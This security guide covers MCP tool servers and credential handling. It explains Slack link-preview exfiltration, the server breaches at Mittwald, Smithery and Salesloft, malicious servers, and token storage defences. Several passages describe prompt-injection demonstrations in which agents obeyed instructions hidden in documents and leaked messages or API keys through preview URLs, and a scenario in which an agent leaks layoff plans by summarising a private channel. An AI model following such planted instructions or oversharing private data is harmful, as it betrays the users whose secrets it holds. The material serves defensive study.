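In the Pacman leak, the agent had to publish private data where the attacker could read it. On Slack, an agent can send data to an outsider even by posting in a private channel, if the post includes a link to the outsider's server with the data in its address, because Slack requests that address to build a preview. An agent can also leak a private conversation without any attacker, by posting a summary of it in a channel with more readers.

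### How a preview sends data out of Slack

When someone posts a link, Slack's servers request the page and look for a title, description or image to show below the message. Slack calls this unfurling. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, the servers have to fetch every link in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. Slack tells website owners that the program that fetches the pages, Slackbot-LinkExpanding, downloads as little of each one as it can.

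A web address can carry data as well as a location. Anything after a question mark reaches the web server as part of the request. Suppose an agent posts this invented address in a private channel:

```
https://preview-test.example/page?word=heron
```

If a server existed at that address, its log would gain a line roughly like this:

```
192.0.2.10 - - [01/Dec/2026:10:15:32 +0000] "GET /page?word=heron HTTP/1.1" 404 153 "-" "Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0"
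```

The line begins with the internet address of the machine that made the request, which belongs to Slack, not the user. The time follows, then the requested page, which includes the word "heron". The code 404 means the page doesn't exist, and the last item is the name of Slack's program. The log doesn't show who posted the link or in which channel, but whoever runs the server now has the word. An attacker would want a password or a private message instead of "heron".

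The request reaches the server even if nobody clicks the link. No preview has to appear either, and in this example Slack has nothing to show. Removing a preview from a message is therefore too late to stop the request. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* describes how members can turn off previews in their own settings, but this presumably changes only what they see.

Slack caches the result of each fetch for about 30 minutes, so posting the same address twice may produce only one request. This offers little protection, because changing one word creates a new address.

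### The flaw in Anthropic's reference server

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published several reference servers, including one for Slack. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows that this server left link previews on when it posted an agent's messages. Rehberger had already described how link previews leak data from chatbots, along with a fix, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*.

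In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarize a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained instructions to find the last message in a Slack channel called "matrix", add it to a web address, and post the link in a private channel. The agent followed them, and when Slack requested the link to generate a preview, the request sent the message to Rehberger's server.

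In the other, a developer asked Claude Code to analyze a source code file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent took an API key from the developer's `.env` file and posted a link containing the key, which had never been in Slack before. If such a link points to an image, several of Slack's programs request the image, so the attacker receives the data more than once.

Attackers can also plant text in Slack itself. In 2024, PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* described an attack on Slack's built-in assistant. An attacker who posted instructions in a public channel could extract data from private channels they didn't belong to, even if the victim had never joined the public channel. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* reports that Slack fixed the flaw.

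The reference server never got a fix. Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later, though Rehberger didn't know whether the report had prompted this. Anthropic agreed to public disclosure, and the flaw entered the US government's vulnerability database on 2 July, as NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) records. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025) lists every version of the package as affected.

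The package had more than 14,000 weekly downloads when Rehberger published the advisory, which estimated that potentially tens of thousands of installations were vulnerable. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of installations, since an automated build system can download the same package many times. But people clearly kept using the server. Its npm page, Model Context Protocol's *Slack MCP Server* (2025), shows 19,728 weekly downloads below a deprecation notice.

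### Why one private channel did not contain the leak

Rehberger warned in particular about operators using the reference server's `SLACK_CHANNEL_IDS` setting to limit it to one private channel. Users may then let the agent post without their approval because they assume only the channel's members will see the messages.

A Slack channel's membership determines who can read its messages but doesn't limit which websites Slack contacts to build link previews. A tool that can post only to one private channel can therefore send data to any web server, which meets the last of the three conditions for a leak even if the agent has no browser.

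The limit reduces what an agent can read from Slack, but the agent can still leak that channel's messages, files on the developer's laptop, and anything it gets from other tool servers. A firewall on the laptop wouldn't detect the request to the attacker, because Slack's servers send it.

### Turning previews off

Developers can prevent the leak with two settings in the API call that posts a message:

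```
unfurl_links: false,
unfurl_media: false
```

Rehberger recommended adding these lines to the reference server's functions for posting messages and replying to them. The first setting covers pages that are mainly text, and the second covers images, video and audio. A server needs both because turning off text previews doesn't turn off media previews. With both set to false, Slack doesn't fetch the link.

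Relying on Slack's link preview defaults is unwise because its documentation is inconsistent about them. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, Slack previews all links unless the developer turns this off. The guide to unfurling says the same, but in one of its examples, a link to a text page gets no preview unless the developer asks for one. When Rehberger posted a link to a text page without turning previews on or off, Slack requested the page.

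With previews off, the link is still in the message, but the attacker gets the data only if a channel member clicks it.

An operator who wants some previews can allow them only for listed domains, such as GitHub's to keep previews of pull requests. Rehberger suggested this as a possible addition to the reference server, and korotovsky's *Slack MCP Server* offers it. If a message contains any link to an unlisted domain, the server disables previews for the whole message, because Slack's two settings apply to a message rather than to individual links. The operator should list only sites whose request logs outsiders can't read, which rules out a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain and access to its logs.

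### Previews in newer servers

Korotovsky's server is the safest of the maintained alternatives on this point. It disables posting and link previews until the operator turns them on, and the operator can restrict posting to certain channels.

The software company Zencoder maintains *slack-mcp-server*, a modified version of Anthropic's server. Its README lists changes such as a newer development kit and support for remote connections, but it doesn't mention any change to previews or a setting for them, so Zencoder may not have fixed the flaw.

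Slack's position is also unclear, because it advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages written by a language model but doesn't mention previews in its overview of the official tool server. An operator can check any of these tool servers by having the agent post a harmless link like the one above, but to a web server the operator controls, and then looking for the word in the web server's log.

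Other servers leave the choice to the agent. The tool described in bcharleson's *post_message* has an option for each of the two settings, both on by default. Planted text that gets an agent to post a link can also get it to leave previews on, so fixing the values in the server's own code is safer. StackOne's *Slack connector* also leaves previews on by default. In August 2026, StackOne added the options to its tool for scheduled messages; its ordinary posting tool already had them. A developer who turns previews off has to do so for every way the agent can post.

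The problem also affects other chat services. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a leak through the default Telegram setup of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use from chat apps. PromptArmor also invited people to test their own agents. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio and Slack with certain bots were vulnerable in these tests. The participants chose what to test, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

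PromptArmor wants chat services to offer link preview settings for individual channels. If Slack did this, an administrator could turn off previews in a channel that agents use, even if the tool server's developer had forgotten to.

### The two severity scores

VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US database repeats this score and has none of its own. Rehberger rated the flaw 7.5, or high.

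Both figures are CVSS scores. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, calculates a number from ratings of how an attack works and what it can damage. VulnCheck used version 4.0 with these ratings:

| What CVSS rates | VulnCheck's rating |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network |
| Difficulty and special conditions | Low difficulty, no special conditions |
| Access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
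| Action by a user | None |
| Harm to the tool server | High loss of secrecy; no altered data or outage |
| Harm to other systems | High loss of secrecy, altered data and outages |

The last row is the hardest to justify. A preview request can reveal a secret, but it doesn't change data or shut anything down. VulnCheck may have been thinking of what a thief could do with a stolen API key. If harm to other systems were rated as none and the other ratings stayed the same, the score would be 8.7.

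The rest of the gap may come from the use of different CVSS versions. The older version, 3.1, gives exactly 7.5 to a flaw that anyone can exploit over the network without user action, if it exposes secrets but causes no other harm. Rehberger didn't publish the ratings behind the 7.5, so this is only a likely explanation. If so, both scores reflect how easily an attacker can steal data, but only one also counts further damage elsewhere.

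The rating for user action is also debatable. Nobody has to click the link, but in both demonstrations a user asked the agent to read the attacker's file. Users who approve each post could also notice the link.

Neither score measures how likely an attack is. GCVE's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* (2025) includes a separate assessment, which lists only a proof of concept, rates the technical impact as partial and classifies the attack as not automatable. Snyk's entry gives an EPSS score of 0.13%, the estimated chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. These ratings suggest a much less urgent problem than the 9.3 score does, but a company running the old server with access to valuable secrets still has good reason to replace it.

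### Summaries that reach the wrong readers

Suppose a manager belongs to a private channel where four people are planning layoffs, and to a project channel with 60 members. She asks an agent to search Slack for the week's staffing news and post a summary in the project channel. The agent has her user token, so its search includes the layoffs channel. Slack checks that she may read the messages and post in the project channel. Both checks pass, so the agent posts a summary that includes the layoffs, and at least 56 people outside the layoffs channel can read it.

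The leak happens because Slack checks whether the manager can access the original messages, but not whether her colleagues can. Kemple writes in *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps* that an agent using Slack's search API can find only what "the user running the query is allowed to see". This keeps the layoffs private only if no one else sees the agent's answer to the manager. No one planted an instruction or stole a token, and turning off previews wouldn't have helped.

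Slack's official tool server can search private channels and send messages to any type of conversation. Slack limits searches that start in a public channel, which would prevent some of these leaks, but probably not those caused by an agent in a code editor.

Slack's built-in AI features can also move information between audiences. According to Slack, an automated workflow can send an AI summary of one channel to another conversation or store it in a shared document. Link previews can also move information between audiences, without AI. When a member posts a link to a restricted page, an app may ask that member to log in before it builds the preview, but it then shows the preview to everyone in the channel.

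A host application could check for this before it posts. The post reaches no new readers only if everyone who can read the destination can also read the source. If the post summarizes several channels, everyone who can read the destination must be able to read all of them. In the example, at least 56 of the project channel's 60 members fail this test. Slack's server already has a tool that lists a channel's members, so the host could make the comparison.

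The comparison can miss people who join the destination channel later. If the channel is public, D has to include everyone who could join it. If it is private, new members can still read its older messages. The host also has to record which channels the agent has read, because the finished summary may not show where each fact came from.

A strict rule would also block managers from sharing decisions from a private channel, which they often have good reasons to do. A warning that lists the new readers would probably be more useful. Slack's server can also prepare a draft for the user to read before anyone else sees it. A bot token limited to the project channel would have prevented the leak, because the agent could not have read about the layoffs. Administrator approval helps less, since it controls which apps may connect and not what they post.

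Neither Kemple nor Slack's overview of its tool server mentions an actual leak of this kind, and it isn't clear how often one happens. Such leaks would be hard to find because the logs would contain only permitted searches and posts. In the closest documented case, coding agents accidentally leaked internal screenshots on GitHub.

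## Breaches at companies that hold many customers' tokens

A company that runs tool servers for customers may hold tokens for thousands of them, and one fault in its systems can expose all of those tokens, not just the ones in a single developer's configuration file. In October 2026 an intruder used such a fault at Mittwald, a German web host, to steal customers' tokens and get into their projects.

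### Why one fault reaches every customer

Two kinds of company hold many customers' tokens. A hosting service runs tool servers that other developers wrote. An integration vendor sells a product, such as a chat agent for company websites, that works inside its customers' accounts on other services. Customers connect an account once and expect the product to keep working when they are away, so the company must store each token in a form its software can use at any time.

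Encrypting stored tokens does not protect them from an attacker who can also reach the encryption key. EnterpriseDB's *CVE-2026-6971* (2026) describes a flaw in the company's Hybrid Manager product that let an ordinary user set up a malicious MCP server. When the server ran, the attacker could read the API keys of every user on the system. The API keys were encrypted, but the attacker could reach the encryption key too.

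Someone who tries a tool once and forgets about it may leave a working token with the company that runs it. *Mittwald gehackt*, an article by the Swiss web host Cyberdine Systems, calls forgotten connections the most dangerous because nobody is watching them.

Storing many companies' tokens with one vendor doesn't necessarily raise the average loss. Suppose 200 companies each run their own tool server, and each server has a 1% chance of a breach each year. On average, two companies a year lose their tokens. If a single vendor holds all 200 tokens and has the same 1% chance of a breach, the average is still two (0.01 × 200), but in most years no company loses its token, and in a year with a breach all 200 do. A vendor with a good security team might cut its chance to 0.5%, which would halve the average. But attackers have much more reason to target the vendor, since one successful attack gets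 them 200 tokens.

### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald mainly serves web agencies, which use it to run their own clients' websites. Its MCP server let customers manage their hosting through an AI assistant instead of using mStudio, the company's control panel. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarizes the timeline that managing director Robert Meyer published on 7 November, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, adds the events of the following week:

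- 21 October: The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server.
- From 23 October: The attacker behaves like a normal customer, registers test accounts, and tries simple injection attacks, in which an input contains commands for the program that receives it.
- 27 October: The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later.
- 4 November: Mittwald notices unusual behavior after eight days, locks the attacker's first account, and shuts down the MCP server.
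- 5 November: Mittwald blocks projects that show traces of the attacker. It also disables mStudio logins and SSH, which customers use to run commands on their projects remotely.
- 6 November: Mittwald has examined 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans find no others.
- 7 November: mStudio and SSH are available again.
- Night of 11–12 November: The attackers return through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald takes the site offline and shuts off mStudio and SSH again.
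- 13 November: Mittwald restores all of these services but leaves the MCP server off.

The second attack did not involve the tool server, which had been off for a week. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had accessed its internal systems, and it told the news site heise that nobody had taken over or defaced the website.

In the first attack, the intruder read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A session token keeps a user logged in after the password check. Anyone holding a customer's token could do everything in mStudio that the customer could, in every project the customer had access to. Mittwald ran both the MCP server and the platform behind it, so the intruder could use these tokens without going through the MCP server again.

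The attacker obtained no passwords and didn't need them. Mittwald advised customers to turn on a second login factor, and on 7 November it began to offer passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key. Both measures make it harder to log in as someone else, but they don't stop a thief who has a session token because, as Cyberdine Systems points out, the login has already taken place.

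The figure of 56 is a count of projects. The number of customers involved could be much smaller or larger, because one agency's token might open dozens of projects and several customers might share a single project. The stolen tokens may also have given access to other projects that the attacker never entered.

Cyberdine Systems reported on 6 November that some projects showed traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald informed those customers individually. By 13 November it had found no sign that anyone had published customer data.

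Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked customers' API keys as a precaution, but this could not undo everything the attacker might already have done. An intruder who adds an SSH key to a project can come back without the stolen token. Mittwald therefore told people who had used the MCP server since 27 October to look for SSH users and keys they didn't recognize, and to replace any credentials for outside services stored in their projects. If a project contained a GitHub token, for example, the breach could have spread to GitHub.

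### What Mittwald established and what it inferred

Mittwald says it has established how the attacker got in and what kind of secret the attacker took, but neither claim has been independently confirmed. It hasn't publicly identified the flaw. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that the fault could lie in Mittwald's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. If it was in a library, other companies' servers may have the same flaw.

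Meyer promised a detailed account for the week of 9 November. Cornelißen was still waiting for it on the 13th, and Mittwald does not seem to have published one since.

Mittwald said the attacker used AI tools, which it inferred from the speed of the attack. According to Meyer, the logs show that in some cases "only seconds passed" between steps that would take a person much longer. This is good evidence that the attacker didn't type every command by hand, but weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script also works in seconds. Martin asked Mittwald how it had distinguished AI from a script and got no immediate reply.

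More detailed logs might show whether the attacker used a script or an AI agent. A script repeats steps that its author planned in advance, while an AI agent can read an unexpected error message and immediately try a suitable response. If the attacker repeatedly adapted to such errors within seconds, Meyer's explanation would be much more convincing. Mittwald's customers have to replace the same credentials either way.

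### Smithery and Salesloft Drift

Smithery, a registry of MCP servers that also hosts many of them, had a similar weakness in 2025, but security researchers found it before attackers did. Developers submitted a server's code as a GitHub repository. Smithery built the code into a Docker image (a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run) and ran it on machines rented from the cloud provider Fly.io.

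The repository setting `dockerBuildPath` specified which folder Smithery built from. GitGuardian submitted a test server with this set to `..`, the folder above. Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the repository, so the build included the home directory of the account that ran it. GitGuardian's build instructions sent a list of the directory's files to an address the researchers controlled. A second build sent them the contents of one of those files, which included a Fly.io token.

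Smithery's build system used the token to access Fly.io's store of Docker images. But Fly.io issues the same type of credential for its image store and for controlling machines, and this token had rights to both. The researchers could use it to list 3,243 apps, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run commands on them with full administrative rights. They recorded the incoming traffic on one server and captured a request that contained a client's key for the Brave search service.

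The researchers read the key as it arrived, not from storage. A host that saves no customer secrets can therefore still expose its customers, although an intruder then gets only the keys of people who connect while the intruder is listening. An intruder who controls a tool server can also plant instructions in its results to try to make the customer's agent reveal more.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June 2025. Smithery replaced the exposed token the next day and fully fixed the flaw by 15 June. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, reports no indication that criminals had used the flaw.

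GitGuardian's estimate that an attacker could have taken secrets from thousands of customers is plausible, but it is not a measured count. Some of the 3,243 apps ran Smithery's own systems. Some of the hosted servers may have had no users, while a popular one could have received keys from hundreds of people.

Smithery's failure combined a code fault with a misconfiguration. The unchecked folder setting let the researchers read one directory on a build machine. The token in that directory had rights it didn't need, which let them reach thousands of servers.

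In 2025 attackers carried out the kind of breach at Salesloft that GitGuardian had only shown to be possible at Smithery. Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, connected to customers' accounts on other services, and Salesloft stored the OAuth secrets for those connections. The attackers exploited the way Salesloft stored the secrets and used customers' trust in Drift to get into their accounts. GitGuardian estimates that the breach affected hundreds of companies.

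| | Mittwald | Salesloft Drift | Smithery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company handled | Session tokens for its own control panel | OAuth secrets for customers' accounts elsewhere | API keys that clients sent to hosted servers |
| How outsiders reached it | A flaw in the MCP server | A weakness in how Salesloft stored the secrets | An unchecked build setting, then a token with too many rights |
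| Customers exposed | Unknown; 56 projects compromised | Hundreds of companies | Potentially thousands |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | None known; researchers captured one key in a test |

GitGuardian argues that long-lived API keys make such breaches worse, because owners can't easily narrow what a key permits and a thief can use it for a long time. It recommends OAuth but concedes that OAuth doesn't prevent this kind of theft, citing Salesloft. A vendor that works while its customers are away usually has to store refresh tokens too, so short-lived access tokens give less protection, and the clearer benefit of OAuth is narrower scopes.

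### An earlier case at Slack

Stolen tokens exposed companies' data before MCP existed. On 29 December 2022, Slack learned of suspicious activity on its GitHub account. It found that someone had stolen a "limited number" of employees' tokens and used them to download private code repositories on 27 December (Slack, 2022).

Slack's investigation traced the incident to a compromised vendor, which it didn't name, and found no weakness in its own systems. The repositories contained no customer data and did not include Slack's main code. Slack canceled the stolen tokens immediately, but the thief had already copied the code. Like Salesloft's customers, Slack could lose data through another company's systems even if it protected its own well.

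### Servers that are malicious from the start

An attacker can write a tool server and get users to install it, rather than break into an existing one. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two such servers, which the security company Apiiro found on GitHub. Their stated purpose was to help traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster check their trading volume and reward points.

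The user had to copy the repository and connect a coding agent to it. When the agent started the server on a Windows computer, the server also started a hidden task. In Apiiro's test, this task downloaded an encrypted program after about 18 seconds. The malware included a stealer, which collects secrets from a computer, and a clipboard hijacker, which waits for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one of the attacker's.

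The whole attack happened before the agent called any tool, so the host application's approval prompts could not have stopped it. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped either, because the attack didn't rely on the model. A malicious local server, like other malware on the user's account, can read the configuration files that hold GitHub and Slack tokens. However, Apiiro's findings concern stolen cryptocurrency, and The Hacker News doesn't mention GitHub or Slack tokens among the losses.

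The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, valued at mid-November prices. This total isn't the same as victims' losses, and Apiiro published no count of victims.

Other malicious servers seem harmless at first. In September 2025 a developer uploaded postmark-mcp, an npm package that imitated a genuine tool for sending email through the service Postmark. The malicious version, 1.0.16, followed two days after the 15 September upload, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). That version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The copies included password resets, invoices and internal memos, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*.

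ThaiCERT's dates rule out Techzine's claim that the server forwarded emails for months, since ThaiCERT was already reporting the discovery on 1 October. At 1,500 downloads a week, even two weeks could have exposed a lot of mail. The server didn't need to steal a token because users had given it permission to send their email.

### What to check before installing a server

A repository's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. The fake exchange servers belonged to a larger operation that manipulated GitHub's search, and one of its repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 (93%) looked like bulk-created accounts. A bot had written nearly all of the 26,511 commits, which made the projects look active.

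It is safer to find a tool server through a link on the service's own website. GitHub and Slack both have official servers, so a user of either should have a specific reason to install a stranger's version. If a smaller service doesn't link to any server, users have reason to be suspicious of a repository that uses its name.

Registries differ in how much checking they do. UpGuard, a company that sells security products, compared three of them:

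| Registry | Servers listed | Checks on servers |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP Registry | About 57 | Lists official servers only |
| Smithery | More than 3,500 | 92% unverified |
| MCP.so | More than 16,500 | No moderation; 3 to 15 lookalikes per brand |

Many useful servers come from individual developers, so an "unverified" server isn't necessarily malicious. The table mainly shows that a listing on either of the two larger registries is weak evidence of who wrote a server. GitHub's list is the safest but covers few services, and UpGuard notes that developers don't usually look there first.

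Someone who can read code should check what the server does when it starts, before any tool runs. In the fake exchange servers, the harmful program was not readable, but the code that launched the hidden task was. A tool that only looks up trading points has no obvious need to download an encrypted file. Software package scanners can't replace this check, because the user copied these servers directly from GitHub, not from a package registry.

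People who can't judge the code can first run the server on a separate machine or virtual machine that holds no tokens or other secrets. Apiiro's test shows that problems can appear within seconds. But a first run without problems is only weak evidence that the server is safe, since some malware waits before acting, and postmark-mcp apparently behaved normally until its update.

The check therefore has to cover updates too. A user who had stayed on an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have avoided the line that copied the emails, and a reviewer who compared the two versions could have spotted it. But staying on one version is not a complete defence, because a server's dependencies can still change, as Corelight found.

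## Storing, issuing and revoking tokens safely

Developers can't rule out every faulty or malicious tool server, but they can control where they store a token, how long it works and how quickly they can replace it. Even a well-stored token is usually readable while the server runs, so choosing the right token and planning for a leak matter as much as storing it safely.

### Keychains

An operating-system keychain is an encrypted store for passwords and tokens, which normally unlocks when the user logs in. Oliveira and Fiser point out that GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program, stores its token there by default. GitHub suggests using it for command-line work instead of creating a personal access token.

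GNOME, the project behind a widely used Linux desktop, says its keychain protects secrets from someone who steals the computer, copies the disk or uses another ordinary account on the same machine. It doesn't protect them from a program running in the user's own session, and GNOME calls any suggestion that it could "security theater". Malware like the Shai-Hulud worm can run under the developer's own account, so a keychain may not stop it. But storing a token in a keychain does protect it from malware that only copies files from known locations, and from anyone who reads a backup of the configuration file.

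macOS can ask for a password before a program reads a secret from the keychain. But if a Python script saves a secret there using the keyring library, any other script that uses the same copy of Python can read it without a prompt, according to the library's page on the package registry PyPI. The user can prevent this by removing Python from the secret's list of allowed applications.

### Wrapper scripts

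The script that Oliveira and Fiser wrote for Claude Desktop is called a wrapper because it starts the tool server itself, after fetching the token from the keychain. Their example uses a server for Jira, a program for tracking work:

1. The developer saves the Jira token in the keychain with a small helper script, which doesn't display the token.
2. The developer copies the tool server's configuration and replaces the token in the copy with a reference to the keychain entry.
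3. In Claude Desktop's own configuration file, the developer replaces the command that starts the tool server with one that starts the wrapper.
4. When Claude Desktop runs this command, the wrapper reads the copy, fetches the token and starts the server in a container, with the token in an environment variable.

Neither file now contains the token, so the developer can back up or share both files without leaking it. But the wrapper uses the keyring library, so it has the same gap on macOS.

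The token is also in the server's environment for as long as the server runs. Trend Micro's *Analyzing hidden danger of environment variables for keeping secrets* explains that a process copies its environment variables into every program it starts, including those that don't need them. If a tool server runs Git to fetch code, for example, Git normally receives the token. Oliveira and Fiser recommend keeping secrets out of the environment where possible, but their wrapper doesn't do this.

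A tool server that runs as a Linux service can get its tokens more safely from systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux systems. It can give a service its secrets as files held in memory, which only the service's own user account can read, and it removes them when the service stops. Programs that the service starts don't automatically get a copy, though one running under the same account could still open the file. This method only works if the tool server accepts a token from a file, which many may not do.

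### Vaults

A secrets vault is a separate service that stores secrets and gives them only to programs with permission. It lets a company replace a token in one place instead of on every laptop.

The security company Astrix publishes an open-source wrapper that connects tool servers to a vault. In its example for GitHub's server, the configuration file contains not the token but its address in AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault. The wrapper fetches the token, puts it in an environment variable and starts the server. The documentation lists AWS Secrets Manager as the only supported vault, with three others planned.

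The configuration file contains no secrets, but the running server does, so Astrix's statement that no secrets are present on the local machine is only partly true. The wrapper needs an AWS profile, a set of saved login details, to open the vault. Malware on the developer's account could use the same profile to request the token, and perhaps other secrets. The company can cut off that profile centrally, which it couldn't do with a token in a text file. The example downloads the wrapper from GitHub without fixing a version, so an attacker who took over the project could change the program that handles the tokens.

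Skverer concedes that the wrapper doesn't narrow a broad token's permissions or make a permanent token expire, and suggests having the vault replace tokens automatically. The wrapper fetches the token only at startup, so a running server would keep the old token and stop working when someone revokes it. Skverer's claim that automatic replacement wouldn't affect the tool server therefore seems too optimistic, and operators who replace tokens on a schedule should plan to restart their servers too.

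Coding agents can also use secrets in commands without a tool server. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a wrapper called `asm-exec`. The agent writes a reference such as `{{resolve:secretsmanager:github-token}}`, and the wrapper replaces it with the secret when running the command. The model doesn't need the token, but the token can still enter the model's context if the command prints it.

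### Short-lived tokens

A token's lifetime limits how long a thief who copies it from a running server can use it. With Slack's optional token rotation, for example, a copied token stops working within 12 hours. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, the app gets a new token by sending Slack a refresh token, its client ID and its client secret, which is the app's password. Each refresh token works only once, so Slack's reply also includes a new refresh token.

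| What a thief has | What the thief can do | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Slack token | Everything the token permits | When someone revokes it |
| Slack token with rotation | The same | Within 12 hours |
| Slack refresh token alone | Nothing without the app's client ID and secret | Soon after the app uses it |
| Slack refresh token, client ID and client secret | Get new tokens repeatedly | When someone revokes the app's access |
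| GitHub App installation token | Everything the token permits | Within an hour |

If an app uses its refresh token before a thief does, the thief's copy soon stops working. If a thief who has everything needed for a refresh uses the token first, the thief gets the new refresh token and the app's next refresh fails. An unexplained refresh failure is therefore a possible sign of theft, and operators should investigate it before they reconnect the app. Storing the client secret next to refresh tokens makes this attack easier, since one break-in can reveal both.

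When Slack issues a new access token, it doesn't immediately disable the old one, so two can be active at once. After a developer turns on token rotation, the app's permanent token, including any copy in an old log, also keeps working until the app refreshes its new credentials for the first time. Developers can't turn rotation off again, so Slack advises them to test it on a development version of the app first.

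A short lifetime helps less the sooner someone finds a leaked token. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes an experiment with fake Amazon keys that alert their owner when anyone tries them. The company, which makes tools for finding secrets, put the keys in public repositories on GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. In the first hour, the GitHub key had 43 hits and the GitLab key had two. The Bitbucket key had none in 48 hours. This was a tiny test, but it suggests that a 12-hour lifetime gives little protection to a token published on GitHub. It is much more useful for a token in a log that an intruder reads a month later.

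### One token per user

A tool server for a whole team can use one shared token or a separate token for each person. With a shared token, the platform's logs list every call under the same account, and revoking the token cuts off everyone. With separate tokens, someone who steals one gets only its owner's access. The logs show whose token was used, and only its owner has to reconnect after it is revoked.

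Slack advises developers to link each stored token to its workspace and user, and to delete it when the user uninstalls the app. It also recommends storing tokens only if the app needs them, and keeping them out of error messages, web addresses and logs.

Separate tokens give much less protection if an intruder breaks into the server that stores them all. On Slack, they can also give an agent more access than a shared bot token would. A team whose agent reads only a few project channels may be better off with a bot token, even though Slack's logs then won't show which person made a request.

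A developer who uses several tool servers can create a separate token for each. If the same GitHub token is in three configuration files and someone steals it, revoking it disables all three copies, and the developer may not find out which one leaked.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate program that receives an agent's request without a token, adds the right one, forwards the request to a service such as GitHub and returns the response. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places a broker in a container beside each agent. An audit of the existing agents had found tokens in shell startup files, `.env` files and configuration files that any account could read. With the broker, the agent's container holds no tokens that could end up in such files.

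An ordinary tool server already keeps the token from the model, but a broker gives more protection when the agent can run commands. If Copilot had used a broker in RoguePilot, its environment would have held no GitHub token to steal. The attacker could still have used the agent to send requests through the broker, which would have added the token to each one. The design in *Caging the Agents* therefore also limits the number and size of requests and the addresses they can go to.

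A broker that holds many tokens is also an attractive target. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and applications, as an example. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for their applications and advised users to replace them.

### A test of one broker

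Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's broker on 27 September 2026. They ran code in the isolated environment that the product provides for agents. The code received the name of a connection but no token. One experiment used a connection to GitHub and the other a connection to FRED, an economic data service. The researchers made 16 checks, including these:

- The code called GitHub without supplying a token, and GitHub recognized the account. The broker had therefore added the token.
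- The code searched its environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files, and found no token.
- It sent requests to three websites that return a copy of what they receive. None of the copies contained a token.
- It called OpenAI's API, which rejected the request because it had no login details. The broker had not sent the GitHub token to the wrong service.

The product passed all 16. The successful call to GitHub matters because a broker that never added a token to anything would have passed the other three checks in this list.

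The connection to FRED failed because it was configured to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it elsewhere in the request. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that a broker can store a key safely and still use it incorrectly.

Kenney and colleagues ran sixteen checks on one product, so their results can't show how safe brokers are in general. They also didn't test redirects, which matters because both official MCP kits had a fault that could send secrets to another website after a redirect. They did not verify how the product encrypts stored tokens or keeps customers' data separate.

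The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the broker. Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact, so the maximum is 25:

| Threat | Score without the broker | Score with the broker |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a token to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
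| Someone finds a token where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A log or error message reveals a token | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connection incorrectly | 9 | 6 |

The researchers based these scores on judgement rather than measurement, and their experiments included no prompt injection. The fall from 25 to 12 therefore doesn't mean that the broker stops about half of all prompt injections. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established set of prompt-injection attacks against the product.

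The fall from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets also depends on whether users stop pasting tokens into chats. A broker gives them no reason to paste one, but it can't stop someone who does it out of habit. The researchers also recommend software that detects and blocks secrets in chat messages.

The small fall from 20 to 15 for connections with too much access is the most informative result. If a token can write to every repository, a request through the broker can also write to every repository. In the Pacman leak, a broker would have added the token both to the request for private files and to the request that published them.

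Some brokers also check whether the agent may make each call. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes one written in about 160 lines of Python. The agent receives a short-lived pass that lists what it may do. It can give another agent only a pass with the same rights or fewer. The broker checks the pass without using a model. Each pass works only for the agent that received it, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere.

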